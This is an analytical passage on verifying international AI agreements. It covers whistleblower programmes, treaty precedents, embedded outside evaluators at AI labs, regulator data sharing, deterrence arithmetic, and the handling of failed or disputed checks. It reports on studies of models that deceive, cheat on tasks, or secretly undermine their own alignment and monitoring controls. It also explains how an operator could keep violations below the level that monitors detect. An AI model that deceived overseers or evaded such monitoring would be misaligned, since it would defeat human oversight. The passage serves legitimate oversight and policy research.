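Random challenges would probably miss the 1,000 forbidden answers a day that the operator in the earlier example hid among 17 billion. But if an employee reported which link the requests use and when, and this narrowed the search to 20,000 records, one in 20 of those would be forbidden. Sixty random challenges within that group would then have about a 95% chance of finding at least one forbidden record.

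Those 60 challenges could also expose the employee. If the verifier normally chose records at random from the whole site, it would pick one from that group only about once every nine months. An operator that received 60 challenges about one link and one hour would probably guess that someone had talked, and might check who was working then. The verifier could hide its interest by also challenging 60 records from each of 99 similar groups. That would take 6,000 challenges in total, nearly twice the usual 3,200 a day.

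Large AI projects have many potential whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. These figures probably leave out many others who could notice a violation, such as workers who build and maintain data centres. However, a government could limit a secret project to a few carefully chosen people, and such projects may need fewer people as AI systems do more of the research.

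Scher suggests rewards, anonymous channels, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. A US programme for reporting financial crime pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Rewards could attract false reports, but the verifier could check a report against the workload records before accusing anyone.

Intelligence agencies are a harder case because they often cannot reveal how they know something. If a state says a secret source saw a forbidden training run, the accused operator cannot question the source or check whether the evidence is genuine. An agreement could therefore let states use intelligence to justify a challenge, but require any finding of guilt to be based on records whose hashes both sides already held.

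Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve warrants for searches outside the monitored data centres. The judge could examine the intelligence without showing it to the operator. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial precedent, since it lets a member demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice. According to Scher, no state has ever used this right.

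Information flowing in the other direction is also dangerous. Harack and colleagues discuss military data centres in shipping containers, which a state could move to secret locations while the chips inside kept sending evidence of their activity. A rival might cause a small earthquake and see when each container's sensors registered it. Seismic waves can travel about 6 kilometres a second, so a delay of 50 seconds would put the container roughly 300 kilometres from the earthquake's source. Repeating this from a few different places would reveal the container's position. The rival would need both the sensor readings and the time of each earthquake. Harack and colleagues suggest shielding, less precise sensors, and analysing the readings only inside a protected computer.

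Even a one-word verdict can help spies. Suppose an intelligence agency asks for a check on a site because of a report from one of its agents. A "fail" suggests the agent is reliable, and a "pass" suggests the agent is mistaken or lying. The agency could also invent tips to find out where a rival keeps certain projects. An agreement would need to limit the number of checks based on intelligence and count their results towards the output limit.

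UN weapons inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s relied on intelligence and equipment from governments, and American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq's military. The UN commission that took over the inspections employed its own staff instead of borrowing them from governments. Its head, Hans Blix, wanted governments to give inspectors intelligence but get none back. An AI agreement could adopt the same one-way rule, although governments would still learn from any verdict the verifier announced.

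### Three older sets of rules

The IAEA has the most experience of combining inspections with outside information. It compares a country's declarations and inspection results with satellite images, scientific papers and information from other governments. Its statute asks members to provide information they think would help the agency. In a November 2011 report on Iran, it drew on information from more than ten member states.

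The agency's model safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, forbids it to pass on what it learns to any state, organisation or person, except its governing board and staff who need the information for their work. A later model agreement, INFCIRC/540, requires the agency to protect industrial secrets through strict procedures, which the board must approve and review. The agency must also give a country a chance to explain an inconsistency before drawing conclusions about it.

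These rules let one group of specialists combine almost everything, while other states mostly receive conclusions. But the right to reply is less useful to a country that can't see the evidence. In 2008 the IAEA reported that it lacked permission to give Iran copies of some documents that other states had supplied.

Copying this arrangement for AI would require more trust than nuclear inspections do. Someone who copies a model's weights has the model itself, while an inspector who learns how much uranium a plant contains gains only information. AI records also contain the private conversations of millions of people who have no say in the agreement. And the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, don't have to submit their military nuclear programmes to the IAEA. The agency's record is therefore little evidence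 that those two countries would let an international staff combine their most sensitive secrets.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty takes almost the opposite approach. It provides for 337 monitoring stations and laboratories that look for signs of explosions in the ground, the oceans and the air. A data centre in Vienna analyses the measurements and makes both the raw data and its analysis available to all member states. Each state, not the centre, judges whether an event was a nuclear test, and can also draw on its own intelligence.

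North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, shows why different measurements need to be combined. Seismic stations recorded and located an explosion, but seismic data could not prove that it was nuclear. About two weeks later, a station in Canada detected radioactive xenon. The detection alone did not show where the gas came from, but a wind model traced it to a release in North Korea at the time of the explosion.

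A state may use the shared data, its own intelligence or both to request an inspection. At least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council must approve. This prevents one state from sending inspectors wherever it likes, but it also lets a large group of allies protect one another. The procedure has not been tested in a real dispute because the treaty has not entered into force.

Sharing everything works for earthquakes because seismic measurements contain few secrets, unlike customers' prompts and model weights. Hashes of AI records are closer to seismic data, since every member of an agreement could receive them without being able to read the records. Wide distribution would also make it harder for an operator and a single verifier to alter past records together. The number of hashes could still reveal how busy each site was, so members might prefer to receive one combined hash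 per day.

The third set of rules covers harmless facts that can become sensitive when combined. Executive Order 13526, which governs classified information in the United States, allows the government to classify a collection of unclassified items if the collection "reveals an additional association or relationship". That association or relationship must meet the normal standard for classification, and the separate items must not already reveal it. For example, a list of a military unit's deliveries and a public map might each be harmless but together show the location of a secret base.

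An AI agreement could similarly give a joined dataset its own level of protection, whatever the level of its parts. But the American rule applies only to information that the US government owns, produces or controls. It doesn't protect a company's trade secrets or a customer's privacy for their own sake, and it doesn't bind a foreign government. It also depends on an official noticing that a collection is sensitive, which may happen only after someone has assembled it. The parties to an AI agreement would have to judge how sensitive the joined data was likely to be before they approved the join, perhaps by testing it on made-up data.

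### What auditors may see today

AI companies have recently begun letting outsiders work inside them. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), leading AI companies committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators access similar to what employees have. Apollo Research is itself an evaluator that studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers.

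In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given such access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. The US nuclear regulator has a similar arrangement. Scher notes that it has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. But those inspectors work for a government agency with legal powers, whereas METR works inside Anthropic by agreement.

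OpenAI chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and gave each a defined task (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI, 16 November). The programme covers the alignment of OpenAI's models (whether they pursue the goals their developers intended), their safeguards and the systems that monitor them.

Two of the assessors have described their part:

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. It will examine training, evaluations and use inside the company, and ask whether a model's written reasoning would reveal such behaviour.
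- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project at OpenAI's offices. Its staff will review how well the company's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks. The project covers only the tests that OpenAI runs in the later stages of training.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers consider the programme much more restrictive than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but agrees that the arrangement does not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI agreed that Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least be able to learn what Apollo could not examine.

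Dividing the work protects secrets but makes some problems harder to recognise. Brundage and colleagues warn that separate checks of models and systems can miss risks that arise from the company as a whole. Suppose one assessor finds that training sometimes rewards a model for hiding its mistakes, and another finds that the company's tests rarely detect hidden mistakes. Each finding might look manageable on its own, but together they suggest that the company is producing a problem it is unlikely to detect.

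OpenAI's announcement has no section on whether the four assessors may pool confidential findings, though it has sections on the scope of the work, the secure workplace, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors can compare what they publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. OpenAI is therefore best placed to see all the findings together, even though it is the company under assessment.

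METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its staff might notice a weakness the two companies share. No known agreement lets METR combine confidential material from both. A company might become less open with an assessor that could carry information to a competitor, even unintentionally.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors give their full reports to a company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees financial auditors in the United States, which could withdraw accreditation from auditors who did poor work. This body would be well placed to compare findings from several companies, but it would need explicit permission, because checking whether an auditor was careful doesn't require using its evidence to investigate the whole industry.

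### What regulators may share

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand information from developers of general-purpose AI models and evaluate the models itself. Article 78 requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and source code, request only data that is strictly necessary, and delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they collected it for. The article does not prevent European authorities from exchanging information with each other. They may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU under agreements that guarantee enough protection.

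The Commission can therefore compare what different developers have told it, which makes it one of the few institutions with a legal basis for combining confidential information about several AI companies. But its power to demand information about a model covers the developer, not the cloud company that rents the developer its chips. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, which an agreement between rival states might most need to cover.

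Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' own figures for the computing they used. None has set up an independent technical way to check those figures. Cloud companies already keep detailed billing records, including chip-hours and the types of chip each customer used, but each company holds only its own records.

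Ansari describes a proposal for cloud companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the customer approaches a legal threshold. The companies would not need to look at the customer's data or code. But a customer could avoid the warning by dividing its work among several providers.

The United States once came closer to having such an institution. Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023, required developers of very large models and owners of very large computing clusters to report to the federal government. Officials could have compared the two sets of reports, but the government revoked the order in January 2025.

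California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and to send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The office and the state's attorney general may pass incident reports and employees' whistleblower reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. Before doing so, they must consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

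The law thus lets one agency receive and combine a company's and an employee's accounts of the same incident. But these are written reports, and the law does not require companies to preserve workload records that could settle a disagreement between the two accounts. From 2027, the state will also publish yearly summaries without companies' names, but there are so few large developers that readers may be able to work out which company some of the incidents involved.

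Neither law would reliably expose the developer that split its training run among three cloud providers. The European Commission could ask the developer for its total, and California might hear about the run if something went wrong or an employee complained. The providers' records could show whether the developer's figure was true, but no known institution is responsible for routinely collecting and adding up those records.

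## What each party must trust, and what happens when results are disputed

Even if an institution were allowed to collect all three providers' records, every party would still have to trust some things it could not check. The table assumes a data centre with network taps and the three-machine analysis room that Cankaya proposes.

| Party | What it must believe | What it can check itself | What it loses if it is wrong |
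|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Its own machine and guards are reliable, the agreed tests contain no hidden leak, and whoever may join its records with others will keep to the agreed question | The source code of each test, and a copy of every hash and verdict that leaves the site | Model weights, customers' data or state secrets, permanently |
| Verifier | All traffic passes through its taps, nobody has tampered with its equipment in the operator's building, and the operator has no hidden data centre | Whether its own machine agrees with the verdict, and random samples of the hardware | Its rival gains a forbidden capability while it keeps to the rules |
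| Third party | Neither rival has compromised its machine or its staff | Its own hardware and software, and whether its result matches the others | Its reputation for neutrality, if it helps to clear a guilty state or accuse an innocent one |
| Users | All the others will run only the agreed tests, delete data on time and refuse to search it for other purposes | Almost nothing, apart from any rules and source code that the parties publish | Their privacy, and in some countries perhaps their freedom |

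Cankaya sorts the equipment by how much each side could trust it. Guards, cameras and sensors would continuously watch the perimeter, the taps' cables, and everyone who enters the building or touches a device. The verifier's sensors would also check the servers for suspicious radio signals and sounds, but would send the verifier only an alarm. Both sides would inspect random samples of the optical parts, the sensors and any seals.

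Neither side would rely on a chip made outside its own country, however thoroughly it was inspected. Both sides would also reject foreign software unless engineers could prove mathematically that it worked correctly. That seems to rule out a shared AI inspector, because nobody can prove that a large model will judge every conversation correctly. Cankaya bases these rules on research experience and conversations with security experts, and asks readers to say where they disagree.

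### Deterring a cheat that wants to stay hidden

No one can guarantee that all this equipment would withstand attacks by a major state, but it doesn't have to be perfect to deter a government that wants to appear compliant. The cryptographers Aumann and Lindell call such a party a "covert adversary", meaning one that cheats only if it expects not to be caught. Cheating does not pay if

p × C > G

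where *p* is the probability of being caught, *C* is the cost of being caught, and *G* is the expected gain.

Suppose a secret influence campaign needs 10,000 chatbot answers a day and would be worth $5 billion to a government over a year. If other countries discovered it, sanctions and lost trade would cost the government $50 billion. At the site in the earlier examples, which produces 17 billion answers a day, 3,200 random challenges a day would have about a 50% chance of finding at least one forbidden answer within the year. The expected penalty would be $25 billion, or five times the gain.

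If the campaign needed only 1,000 answers a day, the probability of detection would fall to 6.6% and the expected penalty to $3.3 billion, so cheating would pay. The verifier could increase its challenges to 5,000 a day, which would raise the expected penalty to $5.1 billion, just above the gain. It could also add a whistleblower programme. If that had a separate 20% chance of exposing the campaign, the operator would escape both checks only about 75% of the time, and the expected penalty would be about $12.7 billion even with 3,200 challenges a day. Cankaya would keep adding ways of catching the operator until cheating was no longer worth the risk.

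The operator could not cheat undetected by switching off the verifier's equipment, because the verifier would notice that hashes or verdicts had stopped arriving. Instead, the operator would have to make the equipment produce convincing false results that also withstand later checks, which might include cryptographic proofs that are not yet practical.

The assumption of a covert adversary can fail in several ways:

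- A state may be ready to leave the agreement. If it expects most of the sanctions anyway, being caught might cost it only an extra $4 billion. Even certain detection would then cost less than the $5 billion gain, so no number of challenges would deter it.
- The prize may be too large. A government that expects a secret AI project to give it a lasting military lead might accept almost any penalty.
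- The people who cheat may not pay the penalty. An intelligence agency could run a forbidden job without telling the country's leaders, who would bear most of the cost if it came to light.
- Other states may not punish a violation, perhaps because they depend on the cheater for trade.

In these cases, verification can still warn the other members, if it works quickly enough for them to respond.

### Why small leaks matter more than small amounts of computing

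Cankaya wants cheating to be either very likely to be caught or too small to matter, so a verifier might tolerate some hidden work. For instance, 0.1% of a site with 200,000 chips is 200 chips. If these were H100s running at half their peak speed, they would take about 32 years to perform 10^26 operations, but only about four months to perform 10^24, the strict treaty limit mentioned earlier. The amount a verifier could tolerate therefore depends on the rule. Cankaya asks experts how much hidden work would matter and does not give a figure.

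The operator has less room for error, because even a very short secret can be valuable. The harm is also harder to undo, because a government can stop a forbidden training run after discovering it but cannot make a rival forget a secret.

Deterrence also protects the operator less well than the verifier. A large forbidden job leaves many records for the verifier to sample, but the operator may never notice that someone has copied a key, because the original stays in place. The verifier can therefore rely on random samples, while the operator needs to check every outgoing message.

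### When a check fails

A failed check does not by itself show whether the cause was a malfunction or cheating, which Cankaya calls the attribution problem. Cankaya warns that operators will learn to use malfunctions as an excuse if the verifier accepts every failure as one, and that the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every malfunction as cheating. Cankaya gives the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as an example of the danger of acting on ambiguous technical evidence.

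Excuses reduce deterrence because *p* is the probability that the verifier both finds a violation and can prove it. In the example with a whistleblower programme, the government had about a 25% chance of being caught. If it could explain away half of those discoveries, its expected penalty would fall from $12.7 billion to $6.3 billion, not much more than what it would gain from the violation.

#### The record is missing or does not match its hash

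An operator may fail a challenge in this way because it deleted or altered the evidence, but also because a disk failed or the software divided the traffic at the wrong packet.

Some innocent errors are easy to confirm. Suppose a memory error changed one bit of a record that covers 150 packets of 200 bytes each. The record has 240,000 bits, and an ordinary computer could try flipping each one separately in under a minute. If one of these flips restored the match, the operator would have recovered the original record.

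The operator recomputes every hash, so it should also find most mismatches before the verifier does. An agreement could require the operator to report mismatches within a day, before it knows which records the verifier will challenge. Reporting a mismatch only after a challenge would look more suspicious.

#### The rerun gives a different answer

The operator may have used an undeclared model, altered the answer, or hidden extra requests in the batch. But it may also have recorded the wrong software version or batch size.

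Baker and colleagues list other innocent causes. For example, some mixture-of-experts models send each piece of text to a specialised part of the network, called an expert. If one expert is busy with other requests, the software may choose another, which can change the answer. Rerunning the whole batch of requests, instead of just one, solves this. Computers can also differ in how they handle numbers too large for their format.

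Random hardware errors are a poor explanation for repeated failures. Baker and colleagues cite two studies of memory errors, one that found up to about one error per billion hours of a device's operation and another that found up to about 30. At the higher rate, if each of a site's 200,000 AI chips contained 50 such devices, there would be about seven errors a day among 17 billion answers, so random challenges would almost never find one. A faulty chip could spoil many answers, but engineers could trace the failures to that chip and test it.

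Baker and colleagues recommend a second rerun when the first gives a result very different from the record. If the second rerun matches the record, a fault in the analysis room probably caused the first mismatch. If the second rerun differs in the same way, the fault probably lies in the original job, the operator's description of it, or the software that reruns it.

#### The machines disagree

When results are disputed, every party that owns a machine is under suspicion. The operator's machine might be hiding a violation, or the verifier's might be leaking one bit of information through a deliberately wrong answer. The dispute may also come from an ordinary bug, a difference in rounding, or two AI inspectors judging the same conversation differently.

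If two machines report "pass" and the verifier's reports "fail", a majority vote would not settle the dispute, because the verifier's machine may be faulty or may be the only one working properly. The parties could run the same check again, since a random memory error should disappear. They could then give all three machines made-up records in the same format. If the machines still disagreed, engineers could study the problem without seeing any secrets. A disagreement that appeared only with real records would be harder to explain, although an unusual record could trigger an innocent bug.

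### How false alarms could hide real ones

Tests that judge the meaning of conversations will sometimes flag innocent ones. If real violations are rare, most alarms can be false even when the test is very accurate.

Let *v* be the share of records that break the rules, *d* the probability that the test flags a record that does, and *f* the probability that it flags one that does not. The probability that an alarm is real is

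P(violation | alarm) = vd / (vd + (1 − v)f)

Suppose the test detects 99% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of compliant records. At 3,200 challenges a day, the verifier would examine about 1.17 million records a year.

| Share of records that break the rules | Real alarms per year | False alarms per year | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 11,600 | About 1,160 | 91% |
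| 1 in 1,000 | About 1,160 | About 1,170 | 50% |
| 1 in 1 million | About 1 | About 1,170 | 0.1% |

In the last row, the operator produces 17,000 forbidden answers a day. Investigators would receive more than three false alarms a day and about one real alarm a year, so they might have stopped taking alarms seriously by the time a real one arrived.

Counting the alarms would not reveal this campaign. The yearly number of false alarms would typically vary by about 34 through chance alone, so the campaign would have to add about 100 alarms to stand out clearly, which would take roughly 1.5 million forbidden answers a day. The earlier detection rates assumed that the verifier could recognise a violation as soon as it found one, and false alarms make that much harder.

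A second test of the flagged records would help if it made different mistakes from the first. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, it would leave about one false alarm a year alongside the real one. Rerunning the same software would not have this effect, because it would probably misjudge the same conversations.

Human auditors could provide the second test. At 18 minutes per conversation, one person could read all 1,170 in about nine working weeks. This is little work, but the auditor would read the private conversations of more than 1,000 customers who had done nothing wrong.

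Cankaya therefore wants engineers to measure the usual kinds of false alarm and their causes before anyone relies on the system. The two sides would then agree on a procedure for investigating failures. Each stage would involve more disclosure, and the procedure would always end by establishing whether a technical error or deliberate cheating was responsible. Cankaya does not design this procedure, but asks what its designers could learn from the verification of chemical, biological and nuclear agreements.

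### From a question to a penalty

Baker and colleagues set out increasingly severe responses to inconclusive evidence. Evidence might be inconclusive if, for example, five answers from the same group of 1,000 chips failed to reproduce in one week.

The verifier would begin by asking for clarification. The operator might reply that it had updated its software on Tuesday but recorded the old version number. The verifier could check this by rerunning the answers with the new version. Even from this reply, the verifier would learn something about how the operator runs its chips. Baker and colleagues cite arms control research that recommends a permanent commission of experts to deal with such questions promptly and keep misunderstandings from damaging the agreement.

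If the new version did not solve the problem, the verifier could open a focused investigation. It might challenge far more records from those 1,000 chips, interview more of the people who run them, or use additional tests. When findings are unclear, the International Atomic Energy Agency sometimes has a nuclear facility's entire stock of material measured again, which is slow and expensive. The expense gives operators a reason to keep good records. But a focused investigation puts more customers' data through the analysis computer, and many verdicts about one group of chips can reveal more about a particular project than the same number spread across the site.

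The next step is more intrusive verification, which would need the operator's cooperation. The analysis computer might report where in the calculation the numbers first differed, instead of only "fail". Baker and colleagues warn that a few kilobytes of output could expose an algorithm or a small amount of training or customer data, although revealing a large model's weights would take far more output.

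People could also read the operator's declarations directly. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with the operator's employees who know the work best, then gradually allowing more people to see them. As a last resort, the verifier's staff would read the operator's code, which would give up the confidentiality that the analysis computer was built to protect.

In an extreme case, the verifier could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation. At $2 per chip-hour, the rental price that Baker and colleagues use in another calculation, switching off the 1,000 chips would cost $48,000 a day, and switching off all 200,000 would cost $9.6 million a day. A pause would stop any violation on those chips, but it would not affect a hidden data centre. Customers might notice the interruption, and rivals could learn which services depended on the site.

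Some cases may remain unclear even then. Baker and colleagues suggest that the states enforcing the agreement could impose part of the penalty, or all of it with some probability. Otherwise, an operator could divide a serious violation into many ambiguous ones and never be punished. If the full penalty was $50 billion, a 10% penalty for one unresolved case would cancel the $5 billion gain in the earlier example. But innocent operators would sometimes be penalised too, so partial penalties make sense only after a serious attempt to find the cause. The states might also have to justify a partial penalty to allies or the public, which would spread the evidence further.

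Each step can reveal more, so a dishonest verifier has a reason to create suspicious faults and then demand more access. Fault budgets would limit this tactic. The agreement could also require a third party to approve every step beyond clarification, and restore the normal output limit once a case closed. An operator could misuse these protections to delay an investigation, so each decision would need a deadline.

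Baker and colleagues are less confident than Cankaya that investigators can always find the cause, since they intend partial penalties for cases that investigators cannot resolve. Their view seems more realistic for tests that depend on meaning, where experts may disagree about a conversation even after reading all of it.

### What withheld evidence does to outside trust

People who cannot see the evidence may still doubt the outcome of an investigation. Recent reviews of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, show how this can happen, although Anthropic took part voluntarily and the reviews covered risk reports and internal company data rather than records from network taps.

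In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. They read the internal version of the report, while the public received a redacted one. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

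Someone who read only the public version might therefore have trusted the monitoring too much. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, so the public at least learned that the missing examples mattered.

Anthropic withheld more from a second project, which studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

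METR could still publish its main conclusions, state that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore knew roughly what was missing but could not judge it. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion.

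METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based partly on private data, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. However, METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A British House of Commons committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions in the assessment of its research. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a reply dated 4 December to provide the full report or the missing information. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off the company was still assessing.

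A bare "pass" from an analysis computer would give outsiders even less to judge than METR's readers had. The parties could publish the hash of any evidence they withheld, so that a second auditor allowed to see it could later confirm it was the same evidence. They could also follow METR's example and state, in as little as one bit, whether the operator had withheld anything that affected the verdict.
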